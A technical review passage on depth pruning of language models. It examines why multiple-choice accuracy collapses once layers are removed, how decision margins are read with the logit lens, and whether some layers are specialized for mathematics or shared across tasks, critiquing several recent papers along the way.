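In the same experiment, a model with narrower layers gained 6.4 points from its inherited weights, while the 16-layer model gained 3.7. Part of the lead that Minitron's narrower version has on GSM8K may therefore come from keeping more of the original model rather than from its depth, although none of the experiment's eight tests measures arithmetic. Training 16-layer and narrower models from random weights and testing them on GSM8K would show how much of the difference comes from depth alone.

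## 2026: why multiple-choice accuracy collapses suddenly

Next-token loss rises slowly as a healed model loses layers, but multiple-choice accuracy can stay nearly level and then drop to chance within a few more deletions. *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains the drop by following the model's choice from layer to layer.

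They first removed half the layers of Llama3-8B, Llama2-7B and Qwen3-4B, which made accuracy collapse. They then compared the vectors in the shortened and full models using centered kernel alignment, which is high if inputs with similar vectors in one layer also have similar vectors in the other. In Llama3-8B, tested on the harder ARC questions, the averaged output of the last remaining layer most resembled that of layer 24 in the full model. But at the last token, where the model produces its answer, the output most resembled that of layer 9. The shortened model still processed the question much as the deep layers of the full model do, but it had only reached an early stage of forming its answer.

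### Reading an answer before the last layer

A model normally turns the residual stream into logits only after the last layer. The logit lens does this after every layer, which shows what the model would predict if it had to stop there, as *PatchLens* (2026) explains. Shi and colleagues rescale the stream x(l) as the model does before its output step, then multiply it by the output matrix W:

z(l) = W · Norm(x(l)).

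From the resulting logits, they keep only those of the answer options. The decision margin at layer l is

DM(l) = average over questions of [logit of the correct option − highest logit among the other options].

If the correct option has a logit of 3.1 and the others have 2.4, 1.0 and 0.5, the margin for that question is 0.7. The paper's introduction describes the margin as a gap between probabilities, but the formula uses logits.

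The average margin can be negative even when the model doesn't prefer wrong answers. If all four logits are random numbers from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the correct option has the highest logit on 25% of the questions, but the average margin is −0.85 because the formula compares the correct option with the best of three rivals.

The second measure, option frequency, is the share of questions on which each option has the highest logit at a given layer. It shows whether a model that answers badly is spreading its guesses or choosing the same letter every time.

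### Before and after the transition

In the intact models, the margin stays negative through the early and middle layers, then rises quickly above zero and stays there. Shi and colleagues call the layer where it crosses zero the transition point, the layers before it the silent phase, and the layers after it the decisive phase.

| Model | Layers | Transition layer | Layers from the transition onward | Share of all layers |
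|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 32 | 18 | 14 | 43.8% |
| Llama2-7B | 32 | 19 | 13 | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 30 | 6 | 16.7% |

The counts include the transition layer itself and assume that numbering starts at 0.

In Llama3-8B, one option dominates up to about layer 13, whatever the question. Between layers 13 and 18, the choices spread to the other options, but the margin is still negative. After the transition, the model chooses each letter about as often as that letter is the correct answer. Guesses spread evenly over the options would also produce this match on a balanced test, so the positive margin is better evidence that the model has found the answers.

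On this account, layers after the transition mostly strengthen a choice the model has already made, so a model with more of these layers can lose more layers before its accuracy collapses. Shi and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between the transition layer's number and the fraction of layers removed when accuracy collapses, meaning that models with later transitions tend to collapse after smaller cuts.

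Shi and colleagues don't state how many pairs of models and tests the correlation covers, but p < 0.001 would require at least seven. The pairs come from three models, two of which have almost the same transition layer, so the correlation mainly reflects the difference between Qwen3-4B and the two Llamas. Gromov and colleagues' MMLU results fit the same pattern, with much lower thresholds in older Qwen models than in Llama 2.

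### How four scores can hide growing damage

Multiple-choice scoring records only which option has the highest score. The hypothetical example below shows the logits for one question as a model loses layers. The correct answer is B.

| Layers removed | A | B | C | D | Margin | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | B |
| 4 | 2.3 | 5.2 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | B |
| 8 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 | B |
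| 11 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 0.3 | B |
| 12 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 1.4 | −0.1 | A |

After 11 deletions, the margin has shrunk by 90%, but the model still gets full credit. The twelfth deletion lowers the margin by only 0.4 but makes the answer wrong. Next-token loss would change with each deletion, because it depends on the probabilities and not just on their order.

A benchmark contains hundreds or thousands of questions, so its score drops suddenly only if the answers to many of them flip at about the same cut. Suppose the margins on different questions follow a normal distribution. The table shows how accuracy then depends on their average and spread.

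| Average margin | Accuracy, standard deviation 1 | Accuracy, standard deviation 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.9% | 84% |
| 2 | 98% | 75% |
| 1 | 84% | 63% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

When questions have similar margins, the first unit of damage lowers accuracy by about two points and the third lowers it by 34. When the margins are widely spread, each unit lowers accuracy by 9 to 13 points. Picking the highest score therefore produces a sharp threshold only if most questions have similar margins or if the margins shrink much faster near the threshold. Shi and colleagues report averages, which don't show how similar the margins are.

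### Removing one layer after another

Shi and colleagues removed layers one at a time to see when the transition disappears. At each step, they calculated the Block Influence of every remaining layer on 256 ARC questions, deleted the layer with the lowest value and tested the model. Men and colleagues had ranked the layers only once.

If a deletion lowers accuracy too much, the procedure goes back to the full model, removes the same total number of layers in a single step and continues from there. In Llama3-8B, it first removed layers 18 to 24. At eight deletions, it restarted from the full model and removed layers 21 to 28 together, then 19, 20 and 18.

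In both models, the twelfth deletion was the first to remove a layer from before the transition. Llama3-8B lost layer 17, just before the transition, and Llama2-7B lost layer 14. By then, with 37.5% of the layers missing, accuracy had collapsed in both models. After the collapse, the margin stayed negative all the way to the output. Three layers after the transition remained in Llama3-8B and two in Llama2-7B, so the shares in the first table are only a rough guide to how many layers a model can lose.

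Qwen3-4B fits this pattern less well. The fourth layer removed was layer 2, long before the transition, and accuracy hadn't collapsed at that point. Three of the first six layers removed came from before the transition. Shi and colleagues' removal list for this model is therefore a counterexample to their claim that removing layers from the silent phase triggers immediate collapse.

The order of removal also makes the results harder to interpret. Block Influence usually selects deep layers first, so most early layers are removed from a model that has already lost many others. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) finds that cosine similarity, on which Block Influence is based, poorly predicts the damage a removal causes. Removing layers in a different order might therefore move the threshold.

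Removing just one or two layers from the intact Llama3-8B avoids much of this problem:

| Layers removed | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | HellaSwag | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 72.3% | 57.0% | 47.4% | 81.2% |
| 18 | 81.7% | 61.4% | 65.0% | 78.6% |
| 19 | 82.7% | 64.7% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| 17 and 18 | 55.0% | 41.4% | 37.6% | 78.0% |
| 18 and 19 | 65.7% | 54.5% | 51.0% | 77.8% |

Layer 17 matters much more than layer 19 on the first three tests, which supports the idea of a bottleneck just before the transition. Removing layers 17 and 18 made the average margin on ARC-Challenge negative, yet the model still answered 55% correctly, far more than the 25% expected from guessing. A model can therefore keep considerable ability even when its average margin is negative. BoolQ scores barely changed, so the bottleneck doesn't affect all tests with fixed options equally.

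### Noise and fine-tuning

Shi and colleagues also tested the two phases by adding random noise to the stream, scaled to the spread of its values at each layer. Before the transition, noise with a relative variance of 0.02 (about 14% of the normal spread) lowered the margin considerably. After the transition, Qwen3-4B's margin stayed stable at a relative variance of 0.1 (about 32% of the spread).

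They conclude that the early representations are fragile and the later ones robust. But noise added earlier also passes through more layers, which can amplify it and spread it to other tokens through attention. Some difference between early and late layers would therefore appear even without a transition. Comparing layers just before and just after the transition would be a better test, since noise added at either place passes through nearly the same number of layers.

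In the last test, Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B with three passes over the training data, which raised its margin at every removal fraction tested. Fine-tuning partly restored the transition with 37.5% of the layers missing, but with 40.6% or 43.8% missing, the margin still didn't cross zero. They explain that training can improve the remaining layers but can't replace the depth needed to reach a decision.

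The removal list suggests another possible reason:

| Removal fraction | Layers removed | Newly removed layer | Effect of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5% | 12 | 17 | Partly restores the transition |
| 40.6% | 13 | 10 | Margin improves but stays negative |
| 43.8% | 14 | 2 | Margin improves but stays negative |

The larger cuts removed more layers and also reached much earlier ones, so the failure could come from losing layer 10 in particular rather than from having only 19 layers left. Fine-tuning several 19-layer versions, each missing different layers, would distinguish between these explanations.

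*Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (2026) overstates the result when it calls the collapse irreversible even with fine-tuning. Nvidia's 16-layer version of Llama-3.1-8B, a closely related model, came within seven points of the full model's MMLU score after long retraining, so a model with half the layers can still learn to choose correct answers.

Scores after fine-tuning are also an uncertain measure of which abilities the model kept when layers were removed. In a separate comparison, Llama3-8B averaged 84.6% on seven tests after losing ten layers and being fine-tuned, but only 75.9% after losing just layer 19 without fine-tuning. The largest difference was on WinoGrande, where the fine-tuned model scored 88.2% and the other scored 58.1%. The fine-tuning must have taught the model a good deal about these tests, perhaps including their answer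 format.

### Does the transition show when the model decides?

The logit lens can miss information that is already in the residual stream. Belrose and colleagues found that it is systematically biased towards some tokens until close to the end of the network. Shi and colleagues rescale the stream, which puts the layers on a common scale but doesn't remove this kind of bias.

Suppose that at some layer the correct option's logit is always 1 higher than the others, but the lens adds 2 to the logit of A. The margin is then 3 when A is correct and −1 when another option is correct. If each letter is correct equally often, the average margin is zero. A has the highest logit on every question, so the lens would show a model that always picks A, even though the stream contains the right answer. Subtracting each letter's average logit before calculating the margin would remove this bias.

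The tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer, can reveal a model's processing at much earlier layers than the logit lens does. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) examines how a model completes the phrase about the best and worst of times. The logit lens shows the processing that leads from "best" to "worst" only in layers 9 to 11, while the tuned lens shows it from layer 3, six layers earlier. A similar shift in Llama3-8B would move its transition from layer 18 to layer 12.

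However, methods other than the logit lens also show an early preference for one option. Using the tuned lens, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that models leaned towards A in their middle layers on MMLU. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) uses the scores inside attention heads to see which option each head favours. In the first layer of a 28-layer model, all 28 heads favoured A. On questions the model went on to answer correctly, the right option became the most common choice about 68% of the way through the layers.

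Gupta and colleagues also found evidence for two stages without using any lens. They ran a model on a question about whether a text was positive or negative, took the stream's vector at the last token after a given layer, and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering an MMLU question. The model still answered with A, B, C or D when the vector came from an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it came from a later one. The model had therefore settled on a set of possible answers by the later layer. This supports a change partway through the stack, but it concerns which answers are allowed, not which one is correct.

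The layer that determines the choice can also come before the layer where the logit lens reveals it. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) gave the 32-layer Olmo 7B Instruct two versions of the same question with the correct option in different positions. Transferring the last token's vector from one version to the other at layer 24 switched the answer, mainly because of a single attention head. But the answer's logit rose most later, at layers 26 and 29. The decisive layer was the same for HellaSwag and a simple copying task, which suggests that a model can use the same mechanism for different tests.

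Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, also looked at earlier tokens. They trained simple classifiers to predict the choices of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B from the residual stream. Right after the last option in the prompt, a classifier could identify the position of the chosen option from the middle layers. At the tokens just before the answer, classifiers became accurate only in later layers.

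To find out what this early information represented, Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters while keeping the answer texts in the same order. After the last option, the classifiers could still identify the position of the winning text but not its new letter. Near the answer, they could identify the letter. The model seems to choose an answer first and attach a letter to it later. However, changing the early information had almost no effect on the model's final answer, so the model may not use it.

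The transition that Shi and colleagues found may therefore be where the chosen letter reaches the last token, not where the model works out the right answer. When they compared shortened and full models, the average vectors still resembled those of a deep layer but the last token's vector did not, which fits this interpretation. Removing layers before the transition could leave the model with the right answer but unable to pass it to the last token.

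### Arithmetic fails before the threshold

The transition alone also can't explain why arithmetic fails sooner than multiple choice. In Llama-2-70B, GSM8K scores fell as soon as layers were removed, while MMLU accuracy initially stayed level. The layers removed first are deep ones, which matter little for multiple choice, according to Shi and colleagues.

A layer can be almost unnecessary for choosing among four options but essential for writing a correct solution. Layer 18 is the clearest example. Removing it from Llama3-8B left accuracy on ARC-Challenge at 81.7%, only one point lower than removing layer 19 did. Nepal and colleagues found that layer 18 was one of two critical layers for written mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B. The two models have the same architecture but different training, so the comparison isn't exact.

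Margins, measured at every token of a written answer, could explain part of this difference. Suppose removing layers lowers every margin by 0.5. An exam answer with a margin of 3 stays correct, but a written solution with 30 essential tokens stays correct only if all 30 had margins above 0.5. Removing layers would then ruin many written solutions well before it changed most exam answers.

That explanation doesn't directly apply to the one-digit problems in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, which require only one token. The intact Llama model may have solved many of them by small margins, which slight damage could reverse. Alternatively, the removed layers may perform part of the calculation. Measuring the digits' margins after every layer, in both the intact and pruned models, would help distinguish these explanations.

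Shi and colleagues tested only questions with fixed options, and even these can misrepresent what a model can do. On HellaSwag, the intact Llama2-7B had a negative margin at every layer and accuracy close to chance, although Men and colleagues had recorded 71.3% for the same model on that benchmark. The decision margin uses a single logit for each option, such as the logit of its letter, whereas HellaSwag is usually scored by comparing the probabilities of whole endings. Llama2-7B may be able to rank the right ending highest without being able to pick its letter.

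## What the damage shows about shared and task-specific layers

Nepal and colleagues conclude from removing single layers that mathematics depends on specialized layers and factual recall doesn't. Their results are also consistent with at least two other interpretations.

| Reading | What the damage profiles should look like |
|---|---|
| Some layers are specialized for mathematics | Mathematics has spikes at layers that other tasks hardly need, and other tasks may have spikes elsewhere |
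| Every layer serves every task, but tasks differ in how much damage they tolerate | The layers have the same order of importance on every task, with larger drops on fragile tasks |
| Early layers serve every task, and later layers are more specialized | Profiles agree near the start of the stack and differ further up |

A spike on mathematics is consistent with all of these interpretations, and so is a collapse on every test when the first layer is missing. To decide between the interpretations, researchers have to compare how the layers rank in importance on different tasks.

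### How small errors add up

A mathematics spike can appear even if no layer is specialized for mathematics. Suppose a task takes n steps, the model gets each step right independently with probability p, and any wrong step makes the answer wrong. The expected score is then pⁿ. If removing a layer lowers p to q, the score falls to (q/p)ⁿ of its original value. The table shows the effect when accuracy per step falls from 99% to 95%.

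| Steps | Full model | Reduced model | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 95.0% | 96% |
| 5 | 95.1% | 77.4% | 81% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 0.6% | 1.6% |

The damage to each step is the same in every row, but the one-step task hardly suffers and the hundred-step task becomes almost impossible.

Long tasks also magnify small differences between layers. Suppose removing a typical layer lowers accuracy per step from 99% to 98.5%, while removing the most important layer lowers it to 95%. On a one-step task, the model retains 99.5% of its original accuracy without a typical layer and 96% without the important one, so the damage profile looks flat. On a 30-step task, it retains 86% and 29%, so the profile has a spike at the important layer.

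This could explain much of the contrast between mathematics and trivia. If a model loses 70% of its mathematics score and 20% of its trivia score after a removal, then by the formula, mathematics must have ln 0.3 / ln 0.8 = 5.4 times as many vulnerable steps as trivia. These losses are roughly the middle of the ranges that Nepal and colleagues report for the worst removals. The ratio is plausible because a GSM8K solution takes several calculations. The formula is only a rough guide, since models sometimes correct their own mistakes and some steps are harder than others.

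If all layers are shared, though, accuracy on TriviaQA should drop most at the same layers as accuracy on mathematics. Apart from the earliest layers, these are layer 23 in Qwen and layer 15 or 18 in Llama. Nepal and colleagues describe only small fluctuations and no critical layers for trivia. That is evidence against shared layers if the expected drop is 20%. But if mathematics has 30 times as many vulnerable steps, the expected drop is only 4%, which is hard to distinguish from noise on 1,000 questions. Correlating the drops on the two tasks across all layers would be a better test than comparing only the largest drops.

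Compounding errors can't explain the losses on one-digit arithmetic, though the correct answers there may have only a small margin over the alternatives. But if each task can tolerate a different amount of damage, shared layers can explain almost any set of drops. The exception is a pair of removals where one harms task A more than task B and the other harms B more than A.

### Single and double dissociation

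Such a reversal is a double dissociation, like the one between MMLU and XSum in the 7B models that Men and colleagues pruned in two ways. If damage harms one ability and spares another, but no other damage does the reverse, the dissociation is only single. In a hypothetical model, a double dissociation could look like this:

| Model | Arithmetic | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 80% | 80% |
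| Without layer X | 30% | 75% |
| Without layer Y | 75% | 30% |

The result for layer X alone is a single dissociation, which could simply mean that arithmetic is more fragile than recall. The result for layer Y rules this out. If the two removals differed only in the amount of damage, and every score fell as damage grew, the more damaging removal would lower both scores further. But removing X lowers arithmetic scores more than removing Y does, while removing Y lowers recall scores more. The two removals must therefore differ in the kind of damage they do, not just the amount.

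A double dissociation would show only that the two abilities depend on layers X and Y in different proportions, not that X calculates or that Y stores facts. The comparison must use the same model and comparable scoring, and the differences must be larger than the noise.

Removing some layers harms mathematics while sparing knowledge, which is only half of a double dissociation. Nepal and colleagues tested every layer on both abilities and report none whose removal does the reverse. Both abilities need the early layers, whose loss makes the text incoherent. Removing individual weights, however, harmed recall before it harmed the ability to learn from information in the prompt. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, that ability largely survived the loss of 60% to 70% of the weights.

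### A reversal between MMLU and text prediction

The evidence of a reversal between other abilities is better. *A deeper look at depth pruning of LLMs* (Siddiqui, Dong and colleagues, 2024) ranked the layers of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B in several ways, removed the lowest-ranked first, and then measured MMLU accuracy and the average next-token loss on web text.

One of their rankings uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Applied to layers, it averages the difference a layer makes over many versions of the model, each with a different set of other layers missing:

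value(l) = average over sets s of [performance with s and l − performance with s alone].

Unlike single-layer removal, this method can detect layers that perform the same function. Suppose a model scores 80% with layer A, layer B or both, but 20% with neither. Removing either layer alone doesn't change the score, so neither appears to matter. But adding A raises the score by 60 points when B is missing and by 0 when B is present. A's value is the average of these gains, 30 points, and B's is the same.

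Each layer in a 32-layer model can be tested with more than two billion combinations of the other layers, so researchers test only a sample. *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* reduces the work further by concentrating on neighbouring layers, on the assumption that distant layers affect each other less. This may miss some interactions, since Csordás and colleagues found layers that build directly on the output of distant ones.

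Siddiqui and colleagues compared a Shapley ranking based on next-token loss with the usual ranking by cosine similarity:

| Ranking | Layers it removes first | MMLU accuracy | Next-token loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Mostly the second half | Holds up well | Rises more |
| Shapley value for next-token loss | Mostly the first half | Falls drastically | Rises less |

The cut based on one ranking raised the loss more, while the cut based on the other lowered MMLU more. Layers therefore don't contribute to every task in the same proportions. If they did, the same cut would have done more harm on both tests. This rules out the strictest version of the shared-layers reading. However, the experiment removed groups of layers rather than single layers, and it compared MMLU with text prediction rather than with arithmetic.

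Wee, Park and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-based Depth Pruning of Large Language Models*, tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B with several layers missing. Removing layer 29 instead of layer 30 lowered BoolQ accuracy from 62.2% to 38.0%. Accuracy on WinoGrande and on PIQA, which asks for the sensible way to do an everyday physical task, stayed about the same or rose slightly. A second comparison gave nearly the same BoolQ scores as the first, 62.5% and 37.9%.

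Wee and colleagues suggest that layer 30 contains more knowledge relevant to BoolQ and layer 29 more knowledge relevant to the other two tests. Their results suggest the opposite, since the BoolQ score was lower when layer 29 was missing. Even that conclusion is doubtful, because a model that always answers yes scores about 62% on BoolQ and one that always answers no scores about 38%. Exchanging the layers may have done little more than switch the model from always answering yes to always answering no. The intact model scored 82.2%, so the shortened model had probably lost most of its ability to answer these questions before the exchange.

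### Choosing layers for one task

If tasks differ in how much they rely on each layer, the choice of layers to remove should affect which abilities survive. Two common methods, ranking layers by perplexity and ranking them by Block Influence, remove the same nine layers from Llama-2-7B, according to *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026).

Siddiqui and colleagues found that the cosine ranking, the usual way to choose which layers to delete, is close to the best ranking for MMLU but doesn't match the best rankings for other tests. Deleting a single layer using this ranking could lower scores on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge. Some of MMLU's apparent robustness therefore comes from the way researchers choose layers.

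Choosing which layers to remove specifically for MMLU preserved MMLU accuracy even longer. Siddiqui and colleagues calculated Shapley values from the MMLU test questions, so they treat the result as an upper bound. They expect this choice to reduce performance on other tasks more.

*TELL-TALE* (2025) selects layers to remove by measuring accuracy on the task the model will perform. Its greedy procedure repeatedly deletes the layer whose removal gives the highest score on a set of validation questions. Naim, Sharma and colleagues applied it to five models and nine tests, typically with 500 to 1,500 validation questions.

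The first deletions often raised accuracy. Removing a single layer improved Llama-3.1-8B from 39% to 59% on GSM8K-Hard, a selection of GSM8K problems with more than five premises. As the procedure removed more layers, accuracy on GSM8K-Hard peaked earlier and declined faster than on MMLU or ARC-Easy. Repeated deletions therefore harmed mathematics more, even when the researchers chose the layers to suit it.

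The gain of 20 points is surprising, because other single-layer experiments on mathematics mainly found losses. Choosing the best of 32 layers favours lucky results, but luck probably can't explain a gain this large. With 500 questions, the standard error is about two points, so if removing any one of the 32 layers had no real effect, the best result would still show a gain of four or five points by chance.

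Removing a layer could also raise the score by changing how the model writes its answers, without improving its reasoning. This could happen if the scoring program often couldn't read the intact model's answers. Naim and colleagues report similar gains with two scoring methods, but they describe one of these only for multiple-choice questions, so their agreement may not rule this out for mathematics. If the gain does come from better reasoning, the removed layer must have interfered with a task it was supposed to support.

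Wee and colleagues vary which layers they remove from prompt to prompt. They used five common-sense tests to find ten sets of seven layers whose removal from Llama-3.1-8B only slightly increased the loss on correct answers. A small separate model then predicts which set to remove for each prompt. Average accuracy on six tests was 61.9%, compared with 57.2% for one fixed set chosen by perplexity and 74.9% for the full model.

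Their additional tests show where the 4.7-point gain came from:

| How the layers were chosen | Average accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| One set for all tasks, by perplexity | 57.2% | |
| A set for each task, by perplexity | 59.3% | 2.1 points |
| A set for each task, by loss on the answer alone | 61.0% | 1.7 points |
| A set for each prompt | 61.9% | 0.9 points |

Fitting the layers to the task helped, but so did measuring the loss on only the answer instead of the whole text. Nearly half of the total gain came from BoolQ, where accuracy rose from 49.1% to 62.0%, which is about the score a model gets by always answering yes. Rewriting WinoGrande's sentences as questions and answers raised the method's score from 61.1% to 64.2%, so the gain there is partly due to the format.

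Further training removed most of the advantage. After Wee and colleagues trained the shortened models with LoRA, the version that adapts to each prompt led the fixed version by only 0.8 points. This suggests that the right choice of layers to remove depends partly on which mismatches harm performance on a task before further training, as well as on where the model keeps the ability.

The sets of removed layers also provide a test of whether specialization increases with depth. For every task, the method removed layers 20, 26 and 27 more than 80% of the time, and it almost never removed layers 1 to 3 or 5 to 8. The exception was layer 4, which it removed for more than 80% of ARC prompts but fewer than 40% of PIQA and WinoGrande prompts. For those two tasks, it more often removed layers 9 and 10.

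The clearest differences between tasks were in the first third of the stack, while several deep layers were dispensable for all tasks. We would expect the opposite if early layers were shared and late layers specialized. But the method could choose from only ten sets, so whether it kept or removed layer 4 may depend on the other layers in those sets. Also, none of the six tests focuses on arithmetic.

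The location of redundant layers also depends on the model. *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (2026) reports that layers with similar representations are concentrated in particular regions of Llama-3.1 and Mistral-Nemo but spread throughout Qwen models.

### Stages that all text passes through

Layers can have different functions without being specialized for different tasks. Lad and colleagues tested this in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers. They deleted layers one at a time and, separately, swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. On one million tokens of varied text, they counted how often the model's most probable next token stayed the same.

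The models kept 72% to 95% of their predictions after layers were deleted or swapped. This range must exclude the first layer, because deleting or swapping it was catastrophic. Swapping the last two layers also ruined Pythia's predictions, but GPT-2 kept most of its own. Swapping middle layers did less harm than deleting them, which suggests that some of their operations can happen in either order.

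Even 95% agreement can leave many errors in a long answer, though many changes in ordinary text are harmless because several words can fit equally well. In a calculation, no other digit can replace the correct one, but the model may assign that digit a higher probability, making it less likely to change.

Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements and proposed four stages:

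| Stage | Proposed function | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combining nearby tokens into words and names | Deletion and swapping do severe damage, and attention concentrates on nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Building up information about the context | Simple classifiers can extract more information from the stream, but the logit lens shows little progress towards a prediction |
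| Prediction ensembling | Turning this information into likely next tokens | Neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens become more common |
| Residual sharpening | Removing information that is no longer useful | Neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens outnumber those that raise it |

A fact, a line of code and a calculation would all pass through these stages. This suggests that layers near the end are shared, like those near the start, since every task has to produce a next token. Lad and colleagues present the stages as a hypothesis and caution that the boundaries are fuzzy, that stages can overlap, and that particular kinds of token may be processed differently. Averages over a million tokens could easily hide a layer that matters mainly for digits.

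### Do harder problems use deeper layers?

Csordás and colleagues examined how later layers use the work of earlier ones. For most of the main experiments, they ran Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten random examples from GSM8K. They skipped one layer at a time and measured the effect on each later layer:

change(l) = ‖c(l) − c′(l)‖ / ‖c(l)‖.

Here c(l) is what layer l adds to the stream in the intact model, and c′(l) is what it adds when an earlier layer is missing. A value near zero means that layer l does almost the same thing without the earlier layer.

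Skipping a layer in the first half of the model considerably changed what later layers added to the residual stream, while layers in the second half depended much less on one another. Layers in the second half also added less relative to the stream's norm, although contributions grew again in the last few layers. To test the effect on later tokens, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only up to a certain position in the text and measured the change after that position. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect on those tokens, except for a few layers near the top.

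Yet these late layers were about as important as earlier ones for predicting the current token. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mainly refines each prediction instead of preparing results for later use. This helps explain why deep layers matter much more when a model generates text than when it processes the prompt.

The small effect on later tokens also depends on the text staying the same, and the text changes if skipping a late layer makes the model write a wrong number.

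The same team also tested whether models use more depth on harder problems. They calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance e(l):

depth score = sum of l × e(l) / sum of e(l).

The score is the average layer number, weighted by each layer's importance. In a four-layer model with importances of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 2.0. If the importances were 1, 2, 3 and 4 on harder problems, it would rise to 3.0. Csordás and colleagues calculated the score for mathematics problems of varying difficulty and for questions that require linking different numbers of facts, using 20 examples at each level. The score didn't rise with difficulty or with the number of facts.

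This is evidence against the existence of a set of deep layers that the model uses only when a problem requires more reasoning. It agrees with the finding that the critical layers for mathematics were in the same positions at all five difficulty levels of MATH500. But neither result rules out layers that the model uses for every mathematics problem, easy or hard. The samples were small, and the depth score measured effects on later tokens, so it could miss extra computation that late layers do for the current token.

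In a separate experiment, Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the residual stream of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from that of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, suggesting that the larger model spreads similar work over more layers. That would fit the results for Llama 2, whose three sizes reached their MMLU thresholds when similar fractions of their layers were removed.

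The fixed depth may result from training rather than a limit of transformers. Csordás and colleagues trained small models from random weights on mathematics problems, and these models did use deeper layers for later steps, although the team checked this on only four examples. Fine-tuning an existing Llama model mostly failed to produce the same behavior.

The first layers and the output layers both seem to serve all tasks, so these measurements give little support to a simple progression from shared early layers to specialized late ones. Differences between tasks may be easier to find in the middle layers. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Llama-3.1-8B's key-value retrieval stayed near perfect when any layer beyond the first few was removed, while written mathematics needed layers 15 and 18. But retrieval was easy for this model, so it may simply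 have tolerated more damage.

### Needing a layer and computing in it

A layer may be needed only for mathematics without doing any calculation itself. Suppose the residual stream has two locations for storing a number, and the output step reads only the second. Layer A multiplies 6 by 7 and stores the result in the first location. Layer B only copies the result to the second, but removing B would keep the answer from reaching the output step.

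| Model | First place | Second place | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Without A | Empty | Empty | None |
| Without B | 42 | Empty | None |

If multiplication depends on both layers, but layer A does the multiplying and layer B only copies numbers, removing B would damage arithmetic and spare trivia, just as removing a layer that calculates would. Layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B may partly serve to copy numbers, since attention experiments suggest that models of this family bring the numbers in a problem together around that depth.

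A layer may also supply something that is the same for every input. Siddiqui and colleagues tested this by replacing each removed layer with its average contribution, a fixed vector calculated from sample text. This raised MMLU accuracy by five points or more at some removal fractions, even though a fixed vector can't contain the answer to any particular question. Some of the original loss therefore came from removing a constant adjustment that later layers were trained to work with. The threshold didn't move, so the average contribution can't replace everything the missing layers did.

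Repeating this test on GSM8K with Qwen's layer 23 would show how much of the mathematics spike comes from such a fixed adjustment. In an earlier experiment on five attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, using average outputs repaired only a small part of the damage to GSM8K, but a whole layer could behave differently.

A layer can perform a computation without being necessary for the answer, so an ability that survives a layer's removal may still have involved that layer. Lad and colleagues suspect that residual connections make a model more likely to develop parallel paths, which let other layers compensate when one is missing.

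Researchers could learn more by swapping a layer's contribution between problems than by deleting it. Suppose they run a model on 6 × 7 but replace one layer's contribution with the one it made on 8 × 9. If the answer changes to 72, the layer must carry information about the specific problem. If the answer stays at 42, the layer may supply only something general, or another path may already carry the result. To find out whether the layer calculates the product or just moves it, researchers could then train a classifier to read the product from the residual stream at every token position, immediately before and after that layer.
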